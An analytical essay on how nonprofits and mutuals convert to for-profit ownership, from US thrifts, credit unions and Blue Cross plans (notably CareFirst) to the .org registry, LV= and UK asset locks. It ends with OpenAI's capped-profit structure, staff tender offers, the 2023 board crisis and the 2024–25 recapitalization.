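Mutual holding companies were often temporary. Carow, Cox and Roden (2009), in *Demutualization*, followed 86 savings banks that had formed one between 1991 and 2004, and found that 34 later converted fully, after an average of 3.9 years. Announcing the full conversion raised the price of the existing shares by about 12%. Investors may have welcomed the end of a structure that protected managers from takeovers, since banks with a mutual holding company were less likely to be bought. Banks with plenty of capital and few good uses for more also had reason to start with a mutual holding company, and tended to do so.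 The chief executive of one said that a full conversion would have raised more money "than we could profitably put to use".

In the second conversion, the parent did not distribute the shares it had held for its members. The members again received only a right to buy shares, this time at an average discount of 9.9%.

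## Votes, refusals and asset locks, 1995–2023

Rules about prices and subscription rights affect who gains from a conversion. Other rules affect whether it happens, by requiring members to approve it or letting an outsider refuse it.

### Credit unions and the members who don't vote

Credit unions, in which every member has one vote, began turning into mutual thrifts in the mid-1990s. The National Credit Union Administration, their federal regulator, at first required a majority of all members to approve, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. In 1997 a plan at Citizens Community credit union failed because its supporters, though a majority of those who voted, made up less than half the membership.

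In 1998, after lobbying by firms that specialized in conversions, Congress changed the requirement to a majority of the votes cast. Citizens Community tried again in 2001 and converted, with 7% of members voting in favor, 4% voting against and 89% not voting. Under the old rule the credit union would have needed seven times as many votes in favor. In most conversion votes after the change, fewer than 20% of members took part, according to Crofton and colleagues.

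Of the 23 credit unions that became mutual thrifts from 1995 to 2006, all but two had moved toward selling stock by 2011. Shares in those that sold stock rose by an average of 19.9% on the first day, about the same as at other thrifts.

The regulator could no longer require a majority of the members to approve a conversion. It made credit unions tell members more about a conversion, added safeguards for the voting, and sometimes went to court. Crofton and colleagues think this probably prevented some conversions. Only three credit unions converted from 2007 to 2009 and none in 2010, which is consistent with their view. But few people wanted to buy bank shares during the financial crisis in those same years, and there are too few cases to separate the two causes. Almost 7,500 credit unions remained at the end of 2010. Together, those that had left, including nine through mergers and similar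 deals, had held less than 1% of the industry's assets.

### CareFirst: who paid for the bonuses

CareFirst was the nonprofit Blue Cross plan for Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia. In November 2001 it announced that it would convert to a for-profit company and sell itself for $1.3 billion to WellPoint, the company that had grown out of Blue Cross of California. Charitable foundations in the three jurisdictions were to receive the money. All three jurisdictions had to approve the sale, and Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, was the first to examine it. His agency heard more than 100 hours of testimony and reviewed more than 85,000 pages of documents. Its report, Maryland Insurance Administration (2003), is unusually detailed about how insiders behave during a sale.

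CareFirst's executives heard early that they might profit from a deal. In a 1999 presentation, Trigon, the converted Blue Cross plan in Virginia, promised them "new levels of wealth" for the executives of a combined company. In January 2001, before CareFirst formally invited bids, a pay consultant suggested awards of $8.6 million for the chief executive, William Jews, and $2.3 million for the executive vice presidents.

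The board's lawyers proposed paying the executives a bonus only if they got more than a target price, which the board would set before negotiations began. This would have given the executives a reason to bargain hard on the charity's behalf. The board rejected the proposal and approved the merger bonuses only after the price negotiations. Both bidders objected to the bonuses. A Trigon executive testified that he had called them "greedy, stupid and illegal". WellPoint's chief executive, Leonard Schaeffer, testified that WellPoint had to accept them if it wanted to buy the company.

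WellPoint treated the bonuses as part of the price of buying CareFirst, so each dollar paid to the executives reduced the foundations' proceeds by a dollar. When the parties removed about $68 million of the payments in January 2003, after an expert working for the state had criticized them, WellPoint raised its price by $70 million, to $1.37 billion. The executives stood to gain up to $119 million in all, according to Insurance Journal's *Delaware Mulls Dissolving CareFirst Affiliation with Blue Cross* (2004). The $119 million presumably includes severance and other payments.

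Under the revised terms, the executives gave up their severance pay. WellPoint would instead pay them retention bonuses of the same size if they stayed for two years or if it dismissed them without cause. William Jews, CareFirst's chief executive, would get three times his salary plus part of his annual bonus.

Two Maryland rules applied to these payments. The older one barred the charity's officers from receiving any of its assets beyond reasonable pay for work they had done. A buyer can get around such a rule by paying the managers itself, unless somebody can show that the money would otherwise have gone to the charity. In 2002, in response to the CareFirst bonuses, the legislature banned any payment to managers resulting from a sale, whoever made it, except compensation for continued employment. The aim was to keep managers from wanting a sale for their own benefit.

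Larsen found that the retention bonuses broke the newer rule because the executives would receive them only if the sale went through, and WellPoint was already going to pay them salaries, performance bonuses and stock options for their work. The experts disagreed about whether the pay was reasonable under the older rule, but CareFirst lost on that point too because it had to prove that no public money was reaching its officers. Maryland's wording left much less room for the argument lawyers had made at John Hancock, that an executive's award was for value created rather than for promoting the conversion.

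### An auction that ended in a tie

CareFirst invited bids from WellPoint and Trigon. Trigon opened at $1.3 billion and WellPoint at $1.2 billion. CareFirst's side told WellPoint that its bid wasn't competitive, and WellPoint raised it to match Trigon's. Nobody asked Trigon to raise its bid, although Trigon testified that it would have paid up to $1.5 billion. Larsen's staff found the question "how do we go about not choosing highest bidder?" in the notes of a banker who worked on the sale. One CareFirst executive conceded that the managers had wanted the two prices to be close because that made it easier to compare the other terms.

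Those other terms took up many months. William Jews believed that he should run the combined company. Trigon offered to make him chairman but would not replace its own chief executive, and Larsen concluded that this was a significant reason Trigon lost. CareFirst also said that a deal with Trigon could cost 2,000 jobs. Its concern about jobs faded when talks with WellPoint stalled and returned when WellPoint was the favorite again.

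CareFirst's board had no formal valuation before the bidding, so it could not tell whether $1.3 billion was a good price. William Jews, the chief executive, testified that CareFirst was relying on the regulators to set the final figure. The investment bank that arranged the sale later advised the board that the price was fair, and its $13 million fee depended largely on reaching that conclusion. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Study of CareFirst and the Laws Affecting Nonprofit Health Service Plans* (2003), a lawyer who had once represented the chief executive in pay negotiations with the board advised management during the sale without the board's knowledge.

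In August 2002 Blackstone, a financial firm that Larsen had hired, used four methods to value CareFirst, with results from $1.35 billion to $2.25 billion. Over the next six months the share prices of similar insurers fell from about 17 times expected earnings to about 13 times. In February 2003 Blackstone settled on $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion, which was $80 million to $280 million more than WellPoint's revised offer.

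Larsen treated this range as a minimum. Formulas cannot capture what a particular buyer would pay to keep a company from its rival, and he thought a regulator's estimate should be used to check an auction, not replace it. Soon after WellPoint's deal with CareFirst, another insurer, Anthem, had agreed to buy Trigon, which left fewer possible buyers for any second auction.

On March 5, 2003, Larsen refused the conversion. He also faulted the board for ignoring CareFirst's charter, which required it to provide insurance at "minimum cost and expense". His staff found no sign that the directors had ever discussed how to uphold this mission, according to *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003) by Community Catalyst, an advocacy group that had helped the Maryland campaigners. Kansas had refused to let its Blue Cross plan convert the year before, but Community Catalyst considered Larsen's review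 the most developed so far. WellPoint dropped the deal without appealing, according to ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint Gives Up on CareFirst Deal* (2003).

### What a refusal can cost

CareFirst's managers had warned that a refusal would leave the company short of capital for technology and new products. They said it was too small to keep its costs down and might not survive in the long run as it was. If they were right, Larsen's refusal protected the charity from a low price but put the health plan's survival at risk.

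*An Economic Analysis of Health Plan Conversions* (Beaulieu 2004) offers a way to test such arguments by distinguishing two ways a converted insurer can raise its profits. It can create value, if new capital pays for better products or shareholders make the managers run it more efficiently. It can also take value from others, by dropping unprofitable customers or paying doctors less and letting shareholders keep the savings. The insurer can do these things only if regulation and competition leave it room to. A conversion that merely moves value from patients and doctors to shareholders is hard to defend as being in the public interest.

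Refusing a sale also has costs, which depend on what the nonprofit does for the public. William Jews, CareFirst's chief executive, testified that plans like his no longer had to be the insurer of last resort, because Medicare and Medicaid had taken over that role in the 1960s. If he was right, a foundation might have done more good with the money. CareFirst estimated that the sale would bring in $20 million a year in taxes, and a foundation that gave away 5% of the $1.37 billion sale price each year would have spent another $68.5 million. Maryland and its neighbors gave up almost $90 million a year by refusing, which made sense only if a nonprofit CareFirst, perhaps a reformed one, was worth at least that much more to the public than CareFirst under WellPoint.

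Beaulieu tested the claim about size on 299 HMOs, allowing for differences in location, products and networks of doctors. A plan with twice as many members spent only about 3% less per member on administration and 4% less on medical care. Growth beyond about 800,000 members saved almost nothing more, and belonging to a national company brought no further savings. CareFirst's plan in Washington alone had about 925,000 members. It also had nearly half of the market there, while the four national companies had about 10% between them, so it did not appear to be in danger of being forced out.

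The case that WellPoint offered better care was no stronger. Neither CareFirst nor WellPoint's California plan was consistently better on clinical measures such as cancer screening and diabetes tests, but CareFirst did better on eight of ten measures in member surveys. D.C. Appleseed, an advocacy group and formal party to the proceedings in Washington, paid for part of this research, as Beaulieu discloses in an earlier version, *Health Plan Conversions* (2003). The market-share analysis also leaves out Maryland and Delaware. The cost result is harder to dismiss because it comes from plans across the country.

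Blackstone similarly found that CareFirst could pay for its investments as a nonprofit, and that most of the supposed capital shortage came from plans to buy other insurers. CareFirst's profits rose 13% in 2002, to $104 million, according to a bill in the Maryland General Assembly.

### CareFirst after the refusal

The legislature then tried to ensure that the public benefited from CareFirst remaining a nonprofit. In April 2003 it barred any sale for five years, ordered the replacement of the directors from Maryland, and required pay comparable to that at other nonprofits. CareFirst also had to offer policies to individuals and small businesses, subsidize a state program that helped older people buy prescription drugs, and spend the rest of its tax savings on public projects.

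The District of Columbia's insurance commissioner ordered CareFirst to ignore the Maryland law, according to Capital News Service's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003). Delaware's commissioner complained that the law could hurt members in her state by limiting the company's growth, American Medical News (2004) reported. The national Blue Cross association withdrew CareFirst's right to use the brand, and the parties went to court. CareFirst later regained the brand and still uses it.

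The new law did little to restrain pay at first. Jews's annual compensation passed $3 million in 2003, and he earned more than $16.5 million in his last six years, according to American Medical News (2008). When he lost his job, CareFirst proposed $18 million in severance. In 2008 a later commissioner, Ralph Tyler, used the 2003 law to cut the amount to about $9 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Chief Slashes CareFirst CEO Severance to $9 Million* (2008).

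The predicted shortage of capital did not appear. In a letter to Washington's insurance commissioner, CareFirst (2026) put the surplus of its Washington subsidiary at $2.03 billion at the end of 2025, about nine times the level at which regulators may take control of an insurer. That is also more than WellPoint offered for the whole group, though not after adjusting for inflation. CareFirst survived without WellPoint, though it might have grown faster under its ownership.

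### Empire Blue Cross: the state takes the money

New York let Empire Blue Cross convert to a for-profit company in 2002. *Health Conversion Foundations* (Garigan 2004) explains that the usual legal doctrine, cy pres, requires a charity's assets to go to a purpose as close as possible to the original one. New York's legislature instead gave the state 95% of the proceeds, which came to more than $1 billion, and gave the other 5% to a foundation whose board the governor and the legislature appointed.

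Governor George Pataki had agreed with Dennis Rivera, head of a large hospital workers' union, to spend over $700 million of the money on raises for health workers. The union then supported his re-election. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Stop the Looting of Charitable Assets* (2004), an opinion piece by a former foundation president, describes the deal and says the legislature passed the bill at 4:30 one morning without public comment.

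The main dispute was over who should get the shares in Empire, rather than underpricing, because the stock market set their price. Robinson (2003), in *The Curious Conversion of Empire Blue Cross*, argues that the state's move changed the nature of a conversion, because private charities now had to compete with public programs for the money. Previously, the contest had been between nonprofits and companies.

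The state's position had some merit, since nobody elects a foundation's trustees and raises for hospital staff are at least a form of health spending. But a government that will spend the proceeds of a conversion is not a neutral judge of whether it should happen. Consumers Union made this objection when HIP, another large New York health plan, wanted to convert and legislators hoped to use the money to fill a budget gap. Consumer groups sued over Empire's conversion, and a court froze the money, but New York's highest court upheld the law in 2005.

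Other states lost the claim or gave it to someone else. Wisconsin's Blue Cross plan gave $250 million to the state's two largest medical schools instead of endowing an independent foundation. Nevada's plan joined Colorado's in 1996, before Nevada's regulators had valued it. When the Colorado plan later converted, Nevada had no right to any of the proceeds and received only $1.5 million for a children's health foundation, according to Governing.

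### The .org registry, 2019–20

Public Interest Registry, a Pennsylvania nonprofit, runs the register of internet addresses that end in .org. Its parent, the Internet Society, is also a nonprofit and gets most of its income from the registry. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell it for $1.135 billion to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, which would have turned the registry into a for-profit company.

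The seller was a charity and would have kept the proceeds, so managers were not buying a surplus cheaply. The objections were about who would control the registry. Earlier that year ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, had removed the limit on .org prices. There were about ten million .org addresses, many of them belonging to charities, so each extra dollar on the yearly fee would bring the registry's owner about $10 million a year. A charity cannot easily give up an address that its donors know. Ethos promised to limit price increases for some years and to set up a council to oversee the registry's conduct.

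ICANN could stop the sale because its contract with the registry required ICANN's consent to a change of control. ICANN is a California nonprofit, so the state's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, supervised it. On April 15, 2020, he wrote to ICANN urging it to refuse. The board, which had postponed its decision more than once, refused on April 30.

ICANN's board objected to replacing a nonprofit with an owner that answered to investors, and to the $360 million of debt the registry would have carried to help pay for its own purchase. It refused just two weeks after receiving the letter, though it might have done so anyway. The registry remained a nonprofit.

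### LV=, 2021: a majority that was not enough

LV=, formerly Liverpool Victoria, was a British mutual life insurer with nearly 1.2 million members. In December 2020 its board agreed to sell it to Bain Capital, an American private equity firm, for £530 million. Members would have received £100 each, or close to £120 million in total. Like CareFirst's board, LV='s board argued that it needed outside capital to invest and grow.

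The sale needed 75% of the votes cast, and on December 10, 2021 it got 69%. Only about 15% of the members voted, so opponents who made up less than 5% of the membership stopped it.

With turnout this low, the result depends heavily on the rule used to decide the vote. The table applies three rules to LV= and to two American votes. Green Point, a New York savings bank, converted in 1993–94. Its figures count votes rather than people.

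| Vote | In favor, of votes cast | In favor, of all possible votes | Majority of all | Majority of votes cast | 75% of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Point | 75.8% | about 38% | fails | passes | passes |
| Citizens Community, 2001 | 64% | 7% | fails | passes | fails |
| LV=, 2021 | 69% | about 10% | fails | passes | fails |

None of the three boards persuaded half of its membership. Requiring a majority of all members would therefore block almost any conversion at a large mutual, including one that would benefit the members but that too few of them bother to vote on. A simple majority of votes cast lets a small, organized group convert the mutual for everyone else. The 75% rule is a compromise, but it also lets a small group of opponents block a conversion, which would matter if a mutual needed rescuing.

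Merger talks between LV= and Royal London, a larger mutual, ended without an agreement in early 2022. LV= then carried on as an independent mutual under a new chief executive.

### Locking the surplus

A failed vote leaves the surplus in place, and the board can try again, as Citizens Community did. An asset lock removes the incentive to convert by preventing the surplus from being distributed to members. If a mutual has a surplus of £500 million and a million members, its board can offer them an average of £500 each for their votes. Under an asset lock, the £500 million would have to go to a similar body, so members would gain nothing by voting to convert. Charitable assignment at the building societies worked the same way, but only for newer members.

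Even with an asset lock, a buyer can offer the managers better pay, so a lock would need something like Maryland's ban on bonuses to go with it. A lock also takes away members' choice to claim a share of what they helped to build, which they might reasonably want. The objection that a lock would deprive a weak mutual of capital is less serious, because a mutual in trouble has little surplus left to pass on, so a lock adds little to the cost of bringing in new investors.

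Since the mid-2000s, Britain has had statutory asset locks for community interest companies (a type of company for social enterprises) and for some societies that serve the wider community. Ordinary co-operatives and mutual insurers could write a similar restriction into their rules, but later members could vote to remove it. Parliament passed the Co-operatives, Mutuals and Friendly Societies Act 2023 to deal with this.

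The Act lets the Treasury make regulations under which a co-operative, mutual insurer or friendly society (a mutual that provides savings and insurance) could choose to lock its surplus, making it permanently non-distributable. The Treasury had made no such regulations by early 2025, so no mutual could use the lock at that point.

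## OpenAI, 2015–2024: how staff and investors came to hold claims on a charity's company

OpenAI began under a rule at least as strict as the British asset locks. As an American charity, it could not distribute a surplus to anyone, and its founding documents ruled out "the private gain of any person". Ten years later, its current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of claims on its profits in a single sale. The charity had set up a subsidiary company and let it issue these claims, and had not itself converted when the staff acquired them.

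### Startup pay in a nonprofit

The idea of rewarding staff predated the company. In a 2015 email, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, proposed a lab whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit and whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". The email appears in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to two state attorneys general from legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees.

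At first, according to Wikipedia, OpenAI paid its researchers less than Google or Facebook did and gave them no stock options. It spent $7 million on its first 52 employees in 2016, or about $135,000 each, though Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, earned $1.9 million a year. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, turned down offers of two to three times his market value to join.

OpenAI's donors had pledged $1 billion but gave only $130.5 million. By 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company. Elon Musk, the largest donor, testified that he thought his share should reflect what he had given, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in his journal that year, "Financially, what will take me to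 $1B?" Brockman's private note was not a plan, but at least two founders were thinking about their own stakes before the for-profit company existed.

### The company under the charity

In March 2019, OpenAI moved most of its staff, about 100 people, into a new partnership called OpenAI LP, which it described as a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees became limited partners, who share in a partnership's profits but don't run it. The nonprofit owned the general partner, which ran the partnership.

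Each limited partner agreed on a cap with OpenAI in advance. Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could collect at most $1 billion. The nonprofit would receive everything above the caps, a right called the residual claim.

OpenAI also tried to keep directors' financial interests from influencing their decisions. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold a financial stake. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay out profits. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Health Net had no such protection in 1991, when the managers who wanted to buy the HMO dominated its board.

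On the other hand, no regulator publicly valued the assets the charity put in. According to its 2020 tax return, reproduced by Siviq, a site that compiles such returns, the nonprofit "contributed assets" to the partnership. The next year's return, OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), shows the chain of control, with the charity in charge, but leaves blank the box for the nonprofit's percentage of the partnership, so an outsider could not see how much of the company it owned.

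### Who gets paid first

The order of payment became public in January 2023, when Microsoft was about to bring its total investment to $13 billion. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, describes it from deal documents:

1. The first investors get their original money back.
2. Microsoft takes 75% of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft's share drops to 49% until it has made a profit of $92 billion. The other investors and the employees together get another 49%, up to about $150 billion.
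4. Once these groups reach their ceilings, their shares go to the nonprofit.

The remaining 2% in the third step belonged to the nonprofit, according to a Semafor report cited by Mathews and Kahn in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that planning documents that came out in court three years later confirm the $92 billion.

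The table shows what this would mean in dollars, leaving out the first investors' original money. It assumes that the other investors and staff get the remaining quarter in the second step, and that each group's share passes to the nonprofit as soon as that group reaches its ceiling.

| Stage | Profit paid out | Microsoft | Other investors and staff | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft recovers its investment | $17 billion | $13 billion | $4 billion | nothing |
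| Microsoft reaches its ceiling | $188 billion | $92 billion | $92 billion | $4 billion |
| The others reach theirs | $110 billion | nothing | $54 billion | $56 billion |
| Afterwards | no limit | nothing | nothing | everything |

If OpenAI paid out $100 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would get less than $2 billion, but if OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get about $745 billion. The value of the charity's claim therefore depended mostly on whether the company succeeded on the scale its founders talked about, which made the claim very hard to price. Pricing it became the central problem of the 2025 recapitalization.

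The caps were also not fixed. OpenAI negotiated them investor by investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits". Lower caps helped the nonprofit because its residual claim would begin sooner. But *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post that collects the public statements, says the caps would reportedly rise by 20% a year from 2025. If that applied to the whole $150 billion, the ceiling would pass $300 billion by 2029, and each year without profits would further delay the nonprofit's claim.

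### How the nonprofit got down to 2%

Before 2019 the nonprofit owned everything. Each time the company issued new claims to investors or staff, the nonprofit's share of the profits below the caps shrank. Five rounds that each double the number of units would cut a 100% holding to about 3%.

The 2% doesn't prove that the charity made a bad bargain. If investors pay a fair price, the nonprofit has a smaller share of a more valuable company, and the units given to employees compensate them for their work. The nonprofit also gave up profits only up to a limit and kept those above it. But the public had no valuation to check whether the bargain was fair.

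Dilution did not reduce the nonprofit's control of the company, which it held through the general partner rather than through its share of the profits. It could own 2% and still appoint or dismiss the chief executive. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the nonprofit "retains all residual value for the benefit of humanity" and that independent directors held no equity.

### Profit units and cash

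Employees held "profit participation units" rather than ordinary stock, according to Sherwood News. These entitle the holder to a share of future profits. Someone who received $2 million of units capped at ten times their value could collect at most $20 million on them, however well OpenAI did.

OpenAI had no profits to share and expected to lose more than $500 million in 2022. Employees could turn their units into money only by selling them to outsiders, and OpenAI arranged several such sales, called tender offers. These brought OpenAI no cash, because the buyers paid the employees.

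The first reported sale, in 2021, brought in the investment firms Tiger Global, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. Mathews and Kahn describe a 2022 sale to much the same firms at a higher valuation, about $20 billion, which may be the same sale. The next sale took place during the Microsoft talks, and *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* (Victor and Woo) reports that OpenAI told staff the sale was complete. The late-2023 valuation in the table below is inferred from Fortune (2024), which reported that OpenAI's valuation had doubled in a year to $157 billion. Fortune (2025) covers SoftBank's second purchase and the plan for the largest sale, and the final figures for that sale come from Negi's *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained*.

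| Sale | Value of OpenAI | Who sold, and how much |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $14 billion | Existing holders, to venture firms |
| Early 2023 | about $29 billion | Employees and other insiders, to venture firms |
| Pending in November 2023 | about $80 billion | Employees |
| December 2024 | $157 billion | About 400 current and former staff, up to $1.6 billion, to SoftBank at $210 a share |
| By August 2025 | $300 billion | Employees, $1 billion, to SoftBank |
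| Planned in August 2025, completed in October | $500 billion | More than 600 current and former staff, about $6.6 billion |

In the last three sales, staff received up to $9.2 billion, about 70 times all the donations the nonprofit had raised. About 75 people reached the $30 million limit per person in the largest sale and took roughly a third of the money. The others averaged about $8 million each. People who had worked at OpenAI for less than two years could not take part.

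According to Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the financial columnist Matt Levine put the point where the capped claims ended at about $272 billion. Buyers in 2025 paid a price based on $500 billion, so they presumably expected the caps to disappear. Employees who wanted to sell therefore had a reason to want the caps gone too.

### November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss Altman. Helen Toner, a director, later testified about "a pattern of behavior" related to his honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever, also a director, had written the board a memo accusing Altman of consistently lying and setting executives against one another, according to Click2Houston (2026).

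More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned after five days. Sutskever had changed sides and voted for his return, and a new board took over (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Tasha McCauley, a director since 2018, resigned. In court in 2026, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and having Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, approve the new one, according to California Insider. In 2023, Microsoft was arguing that it couldn't control OpenAI because it owned no traditional stake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft's answer to OpenAI inquiry* (2023).

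One explanation for the revolt is money. The pending sale valued OpenAI at almost three times its early 2023 price, and buyers were unlikely to go ahead if the company lost its chief executive and much of its staff. Restoring Altman was the quickest way to save the sale. An employee whose units were worth $1 million at the earlier price had up to $2.8 million at stake.

The other explanation is that the employees trusted Altman and not the board. The board said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid", and its evidence came out much later. Employees who liked their work could not judge whether the board was right, and one of the directors who had removed Altman said he regretted it.

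OpenAI had around 300 employees in January 2023, so at least 400 of those who signed had joined since then. If the pending sale had the same two-year rule as later sales, most of the signers could not have sold anything in it. That would be evidence against the pending sale as their main motive, but much weaker evidence against equity in general, because newer employees also held units, whose value depended on OpenAI surviving.

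Sutskever, a co-founder, voted to dismiss Altman despite having a great deal to lose, so his financial interest did not decide his vote. Either money or loyalty could explain his later reversal. The two were also hard to tell apart at OpenAI, since Altman testified that he had given early employees equity interests of his own, worth several times the $3.75 million he had donated to the nonprofit. People also sign letters circulating among colleagues because they don't want their names to be missing. The pending sale probably doesn't explain the revolt by itself, but nobody can say how many employees would have signed if they had held no units.

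The nonprofit's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and the 2019 rules let only a minority of directors hold a financial stake. But nearly all of the company's value lay in people who were free to leave, which the rules did not address. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the nonprofit was now under the effective control of its own subsidiary. The nonprofit's 2023 tax return, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, still describes the nonprofit as the governing body for all of OpenAI, and lists three voting directors, two employees for the year and net assets of $21.1 million.

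### Did OpenAI have to give its staff equity?

The case for staff equity begins with competition for employees, since Google can offer shares and a nonprofit can offer only salary. OpenAI had 300 employees in early 2023. Paying each of them $1 million a year in cash instead of stock would have cost $300 million a year, more than twice what donors had ever given it.

In 2022, OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data, more than three times its lifetime donations. Altman has said that OpenAI tried to raise the money as a nonprofit and failed. That is a strong argument for selling claims on the company to investors, but it is not by itself a strong argument for giving them to employees, whose cash pay that year came to about $89 million.

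The best argument for the employees is that they created most of the value they later sold, whereas a thrift's surplus existed before its managers bought shares. OpenAI's nonprofit had net assets of about $31 million at the end of 2019. The company was valued at about $14 billion in 2021, after its staff had built the language model GPT-3, and at about twice that by early 2023, after they had released ChatGPT. At trial in 2026, Brockman defended a stake of nearly $30 billion, acquired without investing any money, as the product of "blood, sweat, and tears", according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Health Net's managers had a similar defense, since most of their gain came from growth after the conversion.

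Part of this argument depends on what is counted as the charity's contribution, though. The $31 million covered only cash and equipment, but the charity had also supplied a research team, a reputation and several years' lead. Regulators in the 1980s made the same omission when they counted only an HMO's tangible property. Microsoft's money and computers also created some of the later value.

The evidence that OpenAI needed equity to hire is also mixed. Its first researchers came without any, and some turned down much more money elsewhere. In 2021 about a dozen employees, many of whom worked on safety, left to found Anthropic even though they held units. But it is easier to find 52 people who will join for a cause than 770, and by 2023 every large technology company wanted the same researchers. OpenAI probably could not have stayed at the frontier without giving its staff some kind of equity.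 That supports the capped units employees accepted when they joined, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had to remove the caps on units it had already issued.

Managers of a converting thrift wanted a low share price because they were buying, whereas OpenAI's employees wanted a high one because they were selling in tender offers. The employees bargained with professional investors, so there was little danger of a hidden discount at the charity's expense. That protection disappeared when OpenAI set out to exchange everyone's claims for ordinary shares, because every share that went to the nonprofit left less for the staff and investors.

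## OpenAI, 2024–2025: putting a price on the nonprofit's claim

In October 2024 investors put money into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, some of them made their investment conditional on a change in the company's structure. These investors wanted the nonprofit to give up its control of the company and its residual claim on profits above the caps, neither of which had a market price.

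### An offer of about $30 billion

OpenAI published its plan in December 2024. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder with charitable programs in health care, education and science. In the 80,000 Hours interview *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the plan, points out that it didn't mention AI safety.

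In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit might get a stake worth about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI at its October 2024 valuation, but only 9% at the $340 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking from new investors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Whitmer and three other campaigners, gives both figures. Astral Codex Ten mentions $40 billion.

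The nonprofit would receive shares in a new company rather than cash. The new company would own nothing until it took over OpenAI, so its shares would get their value from OpenAI's business. Astral Codex Ten gives an example. Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the nonprofit's control and would be worth $100 billion without that control. A new company takes over the business and gives the nonprofit 40% of its shares. The nonprofit has swapped an asset worth $30 billion for one worth $40 billion, and the other shareholders have the remaining $60 billion.

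The law forbids a charity to sell an asset for less than it is worth. This sale would meet that requirement, yet six-sevenths of the gain would go to the other side. The law requires a fair price for the old asset but doesn't determine who should get the extra value that a conversion creates. The same is true for OpenAI, although its investors and staff would also have given something up, because they already held capped claims.

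The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, were responsible for enforcing the rule. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She opened a review on October 9, 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reports that her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, asked OpenAI in January 2025 how it planned to move assets out of the charity.

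### Musk's bid

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion in cash for the nonprofit. The directors unanimously refused. Their chairman, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was "not for sale" and called the offer an attempt to disrupt a competitor (Metz 2025).

The bid was more than three times the reported $30 billion. But like some of the 1991 bids for Health Net, it was imperfect evidence of value, because it came from a competitor who may have expected a refusal. Astral Codex Ten repeats a rumor that Musk wanted to make it harder for the directors to look honest when they accepted less from Altman.

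Taylor testified at a trial in 2026 that the directors had thought it wrong for one person to control the mission (Lopatto, 2026). That is a good reason to refuse Musk at almost any price, but it also implies that control was worth a great deal to the charity. The December plan would have given up control for less than half of what Musk offered.

Musk's bid came to about 29% of the $340 billion valuation. The nonprofit eventually got 26% of the company and kept much of its control. It's impossible to tell how much the bid affected this outcome, because the attorneys general were pressing OpenAI at the same time.

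Days after the refusal, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board, which would help it fend off a hostile takeover. Founders often use such rights to entrench themselves. Not For Private Gain points out that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the company, the rights would protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft and do little for the charity. John Hancock's executives had similar protection from takeovers after their insurer converted.

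### The reversal of May 2025

In April 2025 the open letter *Not for Private Gain* urged the attorneys general to stop the plan. It went further than objecting that $30 billion was too little, arguing that no amount of money would advance the nonprofit's purpose more than control of one of the world's leading AI companies. That purpose was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. Selling the company that was trying to build AGI would be hard to reconcile with that purpose at any price.

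A separate coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta that month to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition contained "serious misconceptions". By then the company had already changed its plan, announcing on May 5 that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general.

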